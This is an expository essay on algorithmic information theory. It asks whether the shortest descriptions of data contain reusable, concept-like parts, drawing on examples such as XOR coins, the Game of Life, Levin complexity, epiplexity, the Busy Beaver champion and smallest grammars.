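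As a solution, Ruthenis proposes treating the model as data too. A learner that has worked out the laws of many systems can look for patterns among those laws. Synergistic information may describe what kind of system something is instead of its particular state. There would then be more than two bits of information to describe in total, so the extra bit might not be redundant. Ruthenis warns that this argument is recent and may have an obvious flaw.

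The argument works when one XOR value applies to many observations. If two coins differ on all 1,000 tosses, a program can record this once and then only one coin per toss, which takes 1,001 bits instead of 2,000. But if the XOR changes randomly, recording it along with both coins takes 3,000 bits, and describing the laws doesn't account for the 1,000 bits added to the original 2,000.

A commenter suggested letting the model record that one variable is computed from others, so that it needn't store that variable separately. Ruthenis thought this workable but somewhat inelegant. The change restores the two-bit description, but the XOR is then calculated rather than stored as a part.

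Ruthenis also compares the procedure to partial information decomposition, which divides the total information into unique, shared and synergistic amounts. These amounts can add up correctly because the method doesn't construct a variable for each one, but a program would need those variables.

With XOR, two programs can also do the same job without sharing any information. Muchnik (2002) considers programs that turn a string y into a string x. One ignores y and prints a stored copy of x. Another stores p, the bitwise XOR of x and y, and XORs it with y to recover x. If x and y are independent strings of coin flips, the two programs are about equally long, but x and p have no mutual information. Two learners could therefore use programs of about the same length for the same conversion and store none of the same information.

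### Concepts as mutually recoverable pieces

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, defines concepts using this kind of mutual dependence. Hu calls a set of strings a determination if a short program can recover each string from the others, as with two coins and their XOR. If A is a learner's whole experience and A, B and C form a determination, then B and C are concepts that together describe the experience. The excess information of this split is

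K(B) + K(C) − K(A)

These extra bits come from information the pieces share and from anything in them that isn't in A, as with the extra bits from splitting Kehrenberg's world into prototypes and instances.

Splitting the 300-bit pair into a line and a point gives 100 bits of excess information. Splitting it into the line and the number c, or into the point and the slope, gives none. These two asymmetric descriptions are therefore equally good by Hu's measure, and both are better than the first.

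Pieces with little excess information may also be meaningless. Hu notes the trivial solution of putting everything in B and leaving C empty. Another is to cut the shortest program for A in half. Shen and colleagues prove that a program can compute a shortest description of a string from the string itself and a few extra bits, so A and the two halves form a determination with almost no excess. The halves of the shortest program for any photograph would therefore count as concepts under this definition.

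Hu has concepts compete, using compression methods that a learner can run in practice. The learner assigns new information to the concept that describes it in the fewest bits. With very simple codes, this becomes k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest cluster centre. Hu expects a concept that covers everything to lose information to concepts that compress parts of that information better. This may happen with practical compressors, but the boundaries between concepts would then depend on the learner's limited methods as well as on brevity.

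Hu's measure is more clearly connected to communication. Hu proves that the hints needed to single out a split must contain at least as many bits as the split's excess information. So if people can convey a concept with a very short hint, the split that defines it must have little excess. For example, one person can point out a cat in the first frame of a video, and another can then follow it through the remaining frames.

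Hu also proves that a learner can't always regroup the pieces of a description around a new shared part. The counterexample is algebraically equivalent to the line and the point. Suppose we group the slope a with c, and the intercept b with d. Since ac = d − b, a short program can compute the same 100-bit number from either group. In the small example modulo 7, 3 × 4 and 0 − 2 both equal 5. If we instead group the numbers as a line (a, b) and a point (c, d), no such shared number exists. Whether shared information can be cleanly separated into a part can therefore depend on how the data is grouped.

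### Which data allow clean extraction

For two random variables, Shen and colleagues describe a test of whether any shared information can be extracted. They use a table with a row for each value of one variable and a column for each value of the other, and mark every combination that can occur. Information can be extracted only if the rows and columns can be rearranged so that the marks fall into separate blocks. Suppose two weather stations always agree on whether a day is wet or dry but can otherwise report different weather. The marks form a wet block and a dry block, so either station's report is enough to tell whether the day was wet. If the stations could disagree about this even once in a million days, the blocks would be connected, and the Gács–Körner common information would be zero.

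Almost any pair of noisy measurements fails this test, but the test is too strict for deciding whether a part would be useful. Repeated measurements can make an approximate part almost perfect. If each observer had eleven independent readings of the hidden coin from the earlier example instead of one, a majority vote would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times. Two observers would then almost always agree about the coin, even though the Gács–Körner measure would still be zero.

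Sometimes the only obstacle is a small amount of missing information. A construction by Chernov and colleagues can be pictured as a catalogue and an order. The catalogue has 100 pairs of items, with each item described by 100 random bits, and the order contains one item from each pair. A short program can find any given ordered item in either document. But extracting the whole order from the catalogue takes another 100 bits to specify the choices, or 1 percent of the order's length. A learner could reasonably treat the order as a shared part despite needing these extra bits.

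In other cases, two objects share a great deal of information, but almost none of it can be separated into a part. Chernov and colleagues discuss a theorem of Romashchenko's about pairs of spaces at right angles to each other inside a larger space, again over a large finite field. Two random 10-dimensional spaces of this kind in a 21-dimensional space share about 91 percent of their information, but any string that is easy to compute from both contains almost none of what they share.

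More observations can make shared information separable, even with lines and points. Suppose x consists of two random points on a line and y consists of two other random points on the same line. Each takes 400 bits, and together they take 600, so they share 200 bits. Two points determine a line, so a short program can compute the line from either x or y. The line contains exactly the 200 bits they share, and given the line, the two pairs of points are independent.

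Shared information is therefore most likely to be cleanly separable when each of the things being compared contains enough evidence to identify it. Many everyday objects have parts like this. Ruthenis points out that a dog's head, its paw or a strand of its DNA is enough to identify the animal. A single atom isn't enough, so a learner that compares the dog's atoms one at a time can't extract the concept of a dog from them, however short its description of the whole animal is.

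## Whether simple low-level laws make higher-level concepts unnecessary

A shortest program may not need the concept of a dog, even if a learner can extract that concept from the dog's head or paw. The program might generate every atom of the dog from the laws of physics, without any part that represents dogs. A commenter raised this objection against Ruthenis in 2025, and Ruthenis accepted it, at least at first.

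### The objection

Ruthenis argues in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* that a universe with simple high-level laws, such as those of chemistry or evolution, has a shorter description than one without them. A program could describe the high-level history and then add corrections to fill in the details. It would state each shared fact only once for the whole history of the universe.

The commenter replied that this fails if the lowest-level laws are very simple. Those laws and the starting state already generate the whole history, so adding anything about cells or trees only makes the program longer.

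Ruthenis first suggested that high-level structure could shorten the description of the starting state, because a universe that forms galaxies must have begun with its matter spread out in a particular way. But the known laws of physics can also run backwards, so the complete state at any moment determines all the others. The program needs to describe only the simplest moment and can compute the rest.

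Suppose a gas starts in one corner of a box, with its atoms in a regular pattern, and spreads out over a million steps. A program that contains the starting pattern and the laws can print the state at any later step if we add about 20 bits to specify the step. The later states look chaotic, but none takes much longer to describe than the starting pattern. Ruthenis conceded that a history could be orderly at a single moment and then become chaotic without needing a longer description.

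### Noise and distant digits

The commenter wondered whether constant noise would change the conclusion. If random events keep disturbing the world, the program has to record each outcome. High-level objects might then be common, because they survive small disturbances, but referring to them wouldn't help shorten the program. The program needs only the current state and the random bits to compute the next state, and no description in terms of trees can compress truly random bits.

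Ruthenis then considered a world with no noise whose state consists of numbers with infinitely many digits. Small differences in the starting state grow over time, so the program needs more digits of that state to predict a longer history to the same accuracy. Ruthenis suggested that facts about high-level objects in the distant future might summarise these digits more briefly than listing them would.

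A later reply in the discussion adds that deterministic laws can look random if we round off the state. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, discuss toy systems that behave this way. The systems are deterministic and reversible, and only their starting state is random. But to an observer who sees the rounded state, it appears to change at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value.

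A simpler toy system, which isn't reversible, shows how this affects program length. An object in one of two rooms carries an endless list of decimal digits. At each step it discards the first digit and changes rooms if that digit was 0. An observer sees only which room it is in. If the digits are random, the object changes rooms about once every ten steps, and a record of its room over a million steps takes about 469,000 bits, instead of the million needed at one bit per step.

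A high-level law, "the object changes rooms one time in ten", would give this saving. But the low-level law already implies this law, because one random digit in ten is a 0. A program that contains only the low-level law can compute the probability of each possible record and give more likely records shorter codes, so its code for the record also takes about 469,000 bits. When the digits are random, the chance that any program is more than c bits shorter than this code is at most 2^(−c). Apart from the few bits that state the low-level law, a high-level law can therefore save almost nothing.

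A high-level law can help if the starting digits aren't random. Suppose only one digit in a hundred is 0. This regularity in the starting digits shows up as an object that rarely changes rooms. A code designed for one 0 in ten digits takes about 184,000 bits for a million steps, while a code designed for one in a hundred takes about 81,000.

Ruthenis's proposal therefore works if the starting state has regularities that are easiest to describe through their later effects. It doesn't work if the digits are random, or if a short program can print them. A commenter pointed out that if a short program can print them, a Solomonoff-style learner could recover the full low-level state from rounded observations, probably with a shorter program than one based on high-level objects. The commenter also thought that if high-level structure is what makes a universe likely, it is surprising that the fundamental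 laws are so simple.

### A glider on a small grid

The objection is clearest in a world with no noise and no numbers with endless digits, such as Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four generations, one cell further along a diagonal. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* calls it a "virtual object" because it moves across the grid instead of belonging to any fixed set of cells.

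Suppose a grid of 64 by 64 cells contains one glider, and anything that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite one. To find what the grid looks like after 4,000 generations, a program that updates every cell in every generation makes 4,096 × 4,000 updates, or about 16.4 million. Someone who knows that a glider returns to its original shape every four generations, one cell further along the diagonal, can find the answer almost at once. The glider moves 1,000 cells diagonally, which is 15 trips around the grid plus 40 cells, so it has its original shape and is 40 cells across and 40 cells down from where it began.

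The rule of the Game of Life fits in a table of only 18 yes-or-no entries, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. Adding a definition of a glider to a program that already contains this table only makes the program longer.

If a single glider were all that ever existed, a program could leave out the rule and just move the shape along. But it would need the rule once gliders collided with other patterns.

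A program may still define the shape of a glider to save bits when describing a starting grid that contains many of them, much as Kehrenberg's scheme does for still lifes. But the rules of the Game of Life already determine how a glider moves, so adding a separate law of motion would save only computing time, not bits.

### Charging for time

Levin, whose search procedure Solomonoff used, also proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time:

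Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that print x

If each cell update takes one step, the full simulation's running time adds about 24 bits to its total. A program that prints all 4,096 cells takes at least 2^12 steps, so it can save at most about 12 of those bits. Some of the saving doesn't require the concept of a glider. A program that updates only the 25 cells in and around the live pattern makes 100,000 updates, which saves more than 7 bits by ignoring empty space.

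Storing a glider's shape as a three-by-three grid of cells takes 9 bits. The program also needs code to recognise the shape and move it, so the whole definition could easily take more than 24 bits.

Levin's penalty for running time grows very slowly. Running a simulation a thousand times longer adds only 10 bits, and even a simulation of 10^120 steps has a penalty of just 399 bits. If a program can simulate the whole history of a universe in that many steps, adding all the concepts of chemistry, biology and economics could therefore save at most 399 bits.

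Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior uses a similar penalty for running time to assign probabilities. In a simple version, a program of n bits that runs for t steps gets a weight of 2^(−n)/t, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit. The speed prior doesn't favour the glider any more than Levin's measure does.

A charge proportional to running time can be much heavier. Suppose the simulating program has 200 bits, and adding the concept of a glider takes another 60 but lets the program finish in 5,000 steps. The total costs in bits are:

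| Treatment of time | Simulation | With the glider concept |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 200 | 260 |
| Logarithm of the number of steps | 224 | 272 |
| One bit per million steps | 216 | 260 |
| One bit per 100,000 steps | 364 | 260 |
| Limit of one million steps | Too slow | 260 |

The concept becomes worthwhile once the penalty for computation exceeds one bit per 273,000 steps. If the glider ran for longer, a smaller proportional penalty would be enough, because the concept would save more computation.

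Memory limits can have a similar effect, as the commenter suggested. The simulation needs 4,096 bits to store the grid, while a program that tracks the glider as a single object needs only 12 bits for its position and 2 for the stage of its cycle. A list of the live cells would take 60 bits, but in a crowded grid such a list can take more space than the grid. For a person watching a dog, memory is probably a tighter limit than time, because nobody could store the positions of all the dog's atoms.

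Ruthenis also argues that, because of such limits, agents can survive only in worlds where they can ignore most of the detail. This is a better reason than program length to expect useful high-level patterns. However, a commenter doubted that the patterns an agent could use in a chaotic world would be much like human concepts.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures how long it takes to produce an object from a nearly shortest description. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015) defines the depth of x at significance level β as the least time in which x can be printed by a program at most β bits longer than the shortest program for x.

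If the simulation in the table is the shortest program, the final grid has a depth of about 16.4 million steps at level 0 and at most 5,000 steps at level 60. The extra 60 bits make the program more than 3,000 times faster.

An object can also remain deep as β rises, because no modest addition to its program makes it run much faster. A long computation laid out in Life cells might be like this. Even a heavy penalty on running time wouldn't lead to useful concepts for such an object, because there would be no shortcuts for them to describe. Concepts don't help with a string of coin flips either, because the string is shallow. A program can print it immediately from a stored copy.

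### Counting only the model

The commenter also asked why Ruthenis counted the whole program instead of only the model half of a two-part code. Counting only the model half would exclude noise, and what remained might be high-level structure.

In Vereshchagin and Shen's version, a model is a finite set of strings that contains the data x. The first part of the code describes the set, and the second part gives the position of x in the set, which takes log₂ of the set's size in bits. A model is a sufficient statistic if the two parts together are about as short as the shortest program for x, and the simplest such model is a minimal sufficient statistic. For example, if x is a thousand coin flips followed by a thousand zeros, a good model is the set of all 2,000-bit strings that end in a thousand zeros. The set is easy to describe, and the position takes 1,000 bits.

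But as the commenter recognised, leaving out noise doesn't bring in high-level concepts. Suppose we set each cell of the 64 by 64 grid by a coin flip and run Life for 100 generations. The natural model is the set of all histories that the rule can produce on this grid in that time. The model half of the code contains the rule, the size of the grid and the number of generations. The other half gives the history's position in the set, which identifies the starting grid and takes 4,096 bits. For a typical starting grid, no other code is much shorter. The model doesn't describe gliders, even if they form in every part of the grid.

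A theorem in *Algorithmic statistics revisited* generalizes this point. Suppose the laws of a universe are a 1,000-bit program that takes coin flips as input. The probability that the resulting history has a good model of at most 1,020 bits, plus logarithmic terms, is more than 99.9999%. The simplest good model is therefore almost certainly not much longer than the laws, which makes it too short to contain an encyclopedia of biology.

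### Models that describe the halting problem

When a minimal model is long, its information may have nothing to do with the data. Vereshchagin and Shen show this with a list of all strings whose complexity is at most m. A computer can produce the list by running all programs of up to m bits in parallel and adding each new string they print.

Let Ω_m be the number of strings on the list, and write it as a sum of different powers of two. We divide the list, in order, into groups of those sizes. The group that contains x is a model for x. For example, we would divide 13 strings into groups of 8, 4 and 1. If x is the tenth string, it belongs to the group of four that contains the ninth to the twelfth.

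In binary, 13 is 1101. To find the group, we need only the first two of these digits and the group's size, four. We run the list until twelve strings have appeared and keep the last four. In general, describing a group of 2^s strings takes about m − s bits, and specifying the position of x within it takes another s bits.

Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for any other model of x, one of these groups, possibly from a list with a different m, is no more complex and gives a two-part code that is no longer, up to logarithmic terms. The group contains essentially the same information as Ω_(m−s), the number of strings with complexity at most m − s, and that number is the same whatever the data are.

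The number of different strings that programs of up to k bits can print is information about the halting problem. Someone who knew this number could run all the programs until that many different strings had appeared. None of the programs still running could then print a new string. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) finds that a minimal sufficient statistic can also contain noise unrelated to the halting problem.

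The theorem ignores logarithmic terms, and a very short model can fit within them, so the theorem doesn't imply that a law of gravity is really a statement about the halting problem. The difficulty arises for strings that need long models, and *Algorithmic Statistics* describes such strings as exotic. In a letter quoted in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Levin doubted that strings with much information about the halting problem "could exist in the world". The theorem about a universe driven by coin flips supports his doubt, because a short random process almost never produces such a string.

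The proposal therefore fails for both kinds of string. For ordinary data, the minimal model may contain little more than the low-level laws. For exotic data, the model is longer, but the extra information may be about halting programs instead of trees or cells.

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, discuss a possible repair, which is to require that a short program compute the model from the data and halt on every input. This is roughly the same as requiring a short rule that sorts strings into separate classes. If the data is a text followed by coin flips, the class of all strings that begin with that text qualifies, because a program can read the beginning of any string. A group from the list of simple strings may not qualify, even if it gives an equally short code.

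Such a rule is closer to a concept, since it applies to new cases as well as to the data at hand. But some strings have only trivial models of this kind. The set of all Life histories also meets the requirement, because a program can check whether any given string is one. The requirement can exclude information about the halting problem, but it doesn't require the model to describe gliders.

### Structure for observers with limited time

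Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, combine a limit on time with the idea of counting only the model. Their models are programs that assign probabilities to possible data, and each program must be able to compute these probabilities and generate samples within a time limit T. For data X drawn from some source, the best program P is the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

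The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program. The time-bounded entropy is the second term, the average number of bits still needed to specify the data.

This differs from Levin's measure when applied to pseudorandom numbers. Suppose a generator expands a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The output is simple by Levin's measure, because a short program that contains the seed can print it quickly. But a learner who sees only the output has no practical way to find the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

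Finzi and colleagues also use the Game of Life as an example. An observer with unlimited time can simulate every cell, while one with limited time would do better to learn which kinds of objects appear and how they move.

A time limit can make a concept save bits as well as time. Suppose the learner sees many grids, each with one glider at a random starting position, and has to describe where each glider is 4,000 generations later. If the learner can run only a million steps per grid, it can't update every cell in every generation. Unless it has another shortcut, it has to record each final position separately, at 12 bits per position. A 60-bit law of glider motion replaces these records and shortens the total description when there are six or more grids.

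With a limit of 20 million steps, the learner could simulate each grid and would no longer need the law. Which concepts are useful therefore depends on how much time a learner has. Two learners with similar limits might both describe the world in terms of gliders, while one with a much higher limit might use only the rule of Life. This makes it harder to assume that every learner would find the concepts in a shortest description.

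*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same idea to markets. A risk model can learn from a deterministic simulator of financial crises because it has access only to the simulated prices and has to find a reusable description of them. If the model is also given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse, though whether it does should depend on how long the code takes to run. For example, someone who knows the rule of Life but lacks the computing power to simulate the grid still benefits from knowing how gliders move.

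The theorems don't yet guarantee that much structure of this kind exists. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is only about 20 for a million bits. They note that epiplexity grows much faster in some natural data. One of their practical estimates uses a neural network's excess prediction error during training, which Elmoznino and colleagues also used.

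Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a model contains, not whether that structure is divided into parts. Finzi and colleagues note that parts of a trained network can be useful for unrelated data, but they don't claim that high epiplexity guarantees success on any particular task. Even when a time limit rules out simulating every cell, a tangled shortcut scores better than a tidy law of glider motion if the shortcut predicts equally well and is one bit shorter.

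## What the shortest programs found so far look like

For a few small tasks, people have found the shortest program and shown that no shorter program works. We can examine these programs directly for reusable parts.

### A sign function in four instructions

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that searches for the shortest machine code for a given function. It tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on, and stops at the first one that gives the right answers. It tests each candidate on a few inputs, because nearly all wrong programs fail right away. This let it check 50,000 programs a second, while an earlier version that compared full logical formulas checked about 40. A candidate that fails a test is wrong, so the search can't miss a shorter correct program built from the instructions Massalin allowed.

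The paper's main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. For the Motorola 68020 processor, a compiler produced nine instructions and clever programmers could manage six. The superoptimizer found four:

```
add.l   d0,d0
subx.l  d1,d1
negx.l  d0
addx.l  d1,d1
```

The input x starts in register d0, and the answer ends up in register d1. The instructions also share a one-bit flag called the carry.

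1. The first instruction adds d0 to itself. This pushes the top bit of x, which is 1 for negative numbers, out of the register and into the carry.
2. The second subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1. Whatever d1 held before, it now holds −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise.
3. The third replaces d0 with 0 − d0 − carry. Only the side effect matters: the carry becomes 1 unless x is zero.
4. The fourth doubles d1 and adds the carry. This gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

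Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted", but a reader can name the two quantities it computes. One records whether x is negative and the other whether x is nonzero. The code doesn't keep them fully separate, because in one case the test for zero depends on the carry left by the test for sign. If x is −2,147,483,648, the lowest number that fits in the register, doubling it overflows and leaves 0 in d0. The third instruction would then treat x as zero, but the second instruction prevents this by leaving the carry set whenever x is negative.

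This dependence disappears on another processor. The superoptimizer found a three-instruction version for the Intel 8086. Its first instruction fills a second register with copies of the top bit of x. The next negates x and sets the carry unless x is zero, without using any earlier carry. The last doubles the second register and adds the carry. The formula is the same, but each quantity now has its own instruction, so whether this shortest program is modular depends on the reference machine.

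Neither version calls a subroutine or contains anything worth putting in one. Massalin noticed, however, that some short sequences of instructions appear in more than one program. The pair that extracts the sign also appears in the absolute-value function, and the minimum and maximum functions share a sequence that selects one of two values. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms. They recur as concepts would, but a two-instruction idiom is too short to be worth calling as a subroutine, since the call and return alone take two instructions.

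The longest program in the paper converts eight decimal digits to binary. The input stores each digit in four bits, so the processor reads the digits 4 and 7 as 4 × 16 + 7 = 71. A six-instruction program for two digits corrects this. It divides the 64 from the first digit by 8 and subtracts the result from 71 three times, which gives 71 − 24 = 47. The eight-digit program has 18 instructions and starts with nearly the same six, which correct four pairs of digits at once. It then combines the pairs into four-digit numbers, and those into the answer.

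This program has three clear stages, the first of which replaces four calls to the two-digit routine. But Massalin built the program up from two digits to four and then to eight, so the stages may come from that procedure. A complete search took several hours to reach 12 instructions. A later superoptimizer, described in *A Hacker's Assistant* (Warren, 2008), can handle only four instructions on most machines.

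### The five-state Busy Beaver champion

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that works on an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step it reads the symbol in one cell. Depending on that symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a machine with a given number of states can take on a blank tape before it halts.

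In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. Their computer-checked proof covers 181,385,789 machines.

The contest rewards long running times, but the champion is also a smallest program for its own output. It leaves 4,098 ones on the tape. A four-state machine either halts within 107 steps or never halts, so it can't stop with that many ones. This is the champion's whole program:

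| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

The table gives little hint of what the machine does. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner*, Michael Buro worked out its higher-level rules in November 1990. Michel (2004), in *Behavior of busy beavers*, states them for a tape that contains one block of n ones, with the machine in state A on the blank cell just to the left of the block:

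- if n = 3k, the block grows to 5k + 6 ones;
- if n = 3k + 1, it grows to 5k + 9 ones;
- if n = 3k + 2, the machine soon halts.

Starting from a blank tape, the block's length goes through 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the machine halts. Fifteen applications of these rules account for all 47 million steps.

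No entry in the table divides by three or multiplies by five, but we can trace where those numbers come from. The machine first adds four ones to the block. It then moves left over all the ones except the last, with states A, C and E taking turns. A leaves a 1 unchanged, while C and E each change a 1 to 0, so every group of three ones becomes 001. If two ones are left over at the end, E reaches a blank cell and the machine halts.

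Otherwise the machine sweeps right and back once for each group. Each sweep fills in the group's two zeros and adds two more ones at the left end, so a group of three cells becomes five ones. A block of 3k ones produces k + 1 groups, which become 5(k + 1) ones. The single one left outside the groups brings the total to 5k + 6.

The champion is therefore less tangled than its table looks. Three entries do the grouping and six others do the rebuilding. The machine uses both sets repeatedly, and a reader who has followed the steps can name them. But two of the rebuilding entries, those for C and D on a 0, also help add the first four ones and handle a single leftover one, so changing either would disrupt all three jobs. These entries are reused but not modular, like the drawing routine with cell 7.

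Different programs can follow very similar rules. The runner-up has a different table and halts after 23,554,764 steps. Michel's analysis shows that its block grows from 3k ones to 5k + 3, or from 3k + 2 to 5k + 7, and that the machine halts when dividing the number of ones by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. In 2024 Shawn Ligocki told the mailing list *busy beaver discuss* that many machines, including the five-state champion and the champion with two states and four symbols, simulate equivalent functions of this kind.

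The higher-level rule is thus more stable than the code, as a concept should be. But these machines stand out because they run for a long time, and growing by a factor of about 5/3 until the wrong remainder comes up is a good way to do that. They may be similar more because the contest selects for long runs than because short programs in general are alike.

Machines that nobody selected for long runs also do recognisable things. Blanchard and colleagues describe five-state machines that count in binary, in base three or in Fibonacci numbers. One of them, Skelet #10, which nobody designed, keeps two Fibonacci counters at opposite ends of the tape and would halt only if they got out of step. Other machines are much harder to describe. One runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it starts to repeat itself.

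### Finding the rules without reading the code

*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah et al., 2026) presents an AI system that looks for such rules by observing machines as they run instead of analysing their tables. The system abbreviates each tape as a series of repeated blocks, guesses how the block lengths change, and then tries to prove its guesses in Lean, a proof-checking language.

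As of August 2026, nobody had determined whether 1,094 of the six-state machines halt. The system identified 50 of them as candidates for rules like the champion's. It found and proved an exact set of rules for each of eleven machines that had no earlier published analysis. Simple rules can therefore describe a program whose code has never been explained, so a search for reusable parts should look at behaviour as well as instructions. The other thousand or so machines may follow rules that this method can't express, or they may have no simple description.

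We can fully understand a program's simple rule and still not know whether the program will halt. The six-state machine Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. Dos Santos and colleagues list the machine as unresolved.

### The shortest axiom for logic

An axiom system is a kind of compressed description too, since a few equations imply all the others. Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", can be written with a single operation, a·b, which means "not both a and b". On 29 January 2000, Stephen Wolfram found that one equation is enough to imply all the laws of Boolean algebra:

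((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram calls this axiom about twice as simple as anything known before and reports having shown that no simpler axiom works. None of its subexpressions appears twice, so it has no reusable parts.

One piece of the equation looks wasteful. Whatever the values of a and c, the expression a·((a·c)·a) has the same value as a·c. Using the shorter expression gives another true equation, with four operations instead of six:

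((a·b)·c)·(a·c) = c

This equation is enough together with the commutative law, a·b = b·a, but not by itself. David Michael Roberts mentions a four-operation axiom of this kind in *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, a discussion that Burris began in 2025.

The single equation and the pair of equations both use six operations, but the single equation is shorter, with eight letters and one equals sign instead of ten letters and two. One equation in the pair is the commutative law, which anyone who has learned arithmetic will recognise. The single equation implies this law as a whole, but no part of it expresses the law, so the small saving in length hides a familiar concept.

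Wolfram used software to prove that the single equation is enough to derive Boolean algebra. The Wolfram Data Repository's *Proof of Wolfram's Axiom for Boolean Algebra* lists the proof in 85 rows, ending with three standard axioms for the same operation. Each step substitutes the axiom or an earlier lemma, so the lemmas are separate parts that later steps can reuse. In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, Wolfram points out that each step is easy to check, but that checking them leaves open why the result is true.

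The proof's parts may therefore be modular and reusable without being much like concepts. But the software searched for a proof, not the shortest one, so this isn't evidence of what the shortest proofs look like.

### A program from code golf

A popular task in code golf, where the shortest program wins, is to print the numbers from 1 to 100, but with "Fizz" in place of multiples of three, "Buzz" in place of multiples of five, and "FizzBuzz" in place of multiples of both. Here is a readable solution in Python:

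```
for number in range(1, 101):
    word = ""
    if number % 3 == 0:
        word = word + "Fizz"
    if number % 5 == 0:
        word = word + "Buzz"
    print(word or number)
```

A golfer can do the same thing in 59 characters:

```
for i in range(100):print(i%3//2*'Fizz'+i%5//4*'Buzz'or-~i)
```

The short version still has a test for three, a test for five and a fallback that prints the number. Each test gives 1 or 0, and multiplying a word by the result keeps or removes the word. The expression `-~i` means i + 1.

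Most of the shortening does nothing to tangle these parts. This version has 62 characters and keeps them separate:

```
for i in range(1,101):print((i%3<1)*'Fizz'+(i%5<1)*'Buzz'or i)
```

The last three characters disappear when the loop counts from 0 to 99 instead of from 1 to 100. The tests no longer need brackets, but both tests and the fallback now have to correct for a counter that is one too low. Changing the starting number would mean changing all three. In this program, the last cut in length comes from making the parts depend on each other, though one example doesn't show how often that happens.

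The two tests also follow the same pattern, but the golfer writes it out twice. Defining a function for it would take 24 characters and each use would save two, so by the break-even rule it would shorten the program only if there were thirteen or more words.

### Many smallest grammars for one string

The smallest-grammar problem is to find the shortest set of rewriting rules that generates one given string and nothing else. A grammar's size is the total number of symbols to the right of the arrows in its rules. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the smallest size is computable, because a program can try every grammar whose size is at most the length of the string.

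In *Approximating the Smallest Grammar* (2002), Moses Charikar and colleagues use the string "a rose is a rose is a rose", with S as the starting symbol:

- S → BBA
- A → a rose
- B → A is

If we count spaces, the string has 26 characters and the grammar has 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 symbols. Both named parts are reused. Chen (2026), in *Exact Algorithms and Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem*, shows that every rule in a smallest grammar, except the starting one, is used at least twice. If a rule were used only once, replacing that use with the rule's contents and deleting the rule would save a symbol.

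Brevity therefore forces reuse in this restricted language, but it doesn't determine which parts are reused. In the grammar above, B stands for "a rose is", which isn't a natural phrase in English. Another 14-symbol grammar uses S → ABB and lets B stand for "is a rose", a verb with its complement.

Ties like this are easy to produce. Writing out a two-symbol sequence twice takes four symbols. Giving it a rule also takes four, two for the definition and one for each of the two uses. As Chen notes, removing such a rule leaves the size unchanged, so a smallest grammar may include it or leave it out.

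Finding a smallest grammar is hard, and Charikar and colleagues report that even getting within a small constant factor of the smallest size is hard. Chen proves that the problem is NP-complete for strings with only two symbols, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. One of Chen's exact algorithms takes roughly 1.87^n steps for a string of n symbols, or about 10^27 steps for 100 symbols. The running time of another, based on a theorem from an OpenAI preprint, grows more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of n.

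In *The Smallest Grammar Problem as Constituents Choice and Minimal Grammar Parsing*, Carrascosa, Coste and colleagues (2011) proved that the number of equally small grammars for a string can grow exponentially with the string's length, and that two smallest grammars for the same string may have no named part in common.

The number of equally short ways to write a string can be exponential even if the parts are fixed. Suppose the string is "aba" repeated k times and the grammar must have one rule for "ab" and another for "ba". Each "aba" can be either the first rule followed by "a", or "a" followed by the second rule. These choices are independent, so there are 2^k equally short ways to write the whole string.

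Carrascosa and colleagues then looked at two English texts and a DNA sequence. They used the best grammar their algorithm could find for each one, counted the equally small grammars with the same list of parts, and compared random pairs. Each grammar groups some stretches of the text into units, and the percentages below measure how far two grammars' groupings overlap on average:

| Text | Equally small grammars | All groupings | Longer than 4 symbols | Longer than 10 symbols |
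|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice in Wonderland* | 8 × 10^936 | 78% | 90% | 92% |
| *As You Like It* | 7 × 10^968 | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| Human DNA | 2 × 10^497 | 67% | 82% | 100% |

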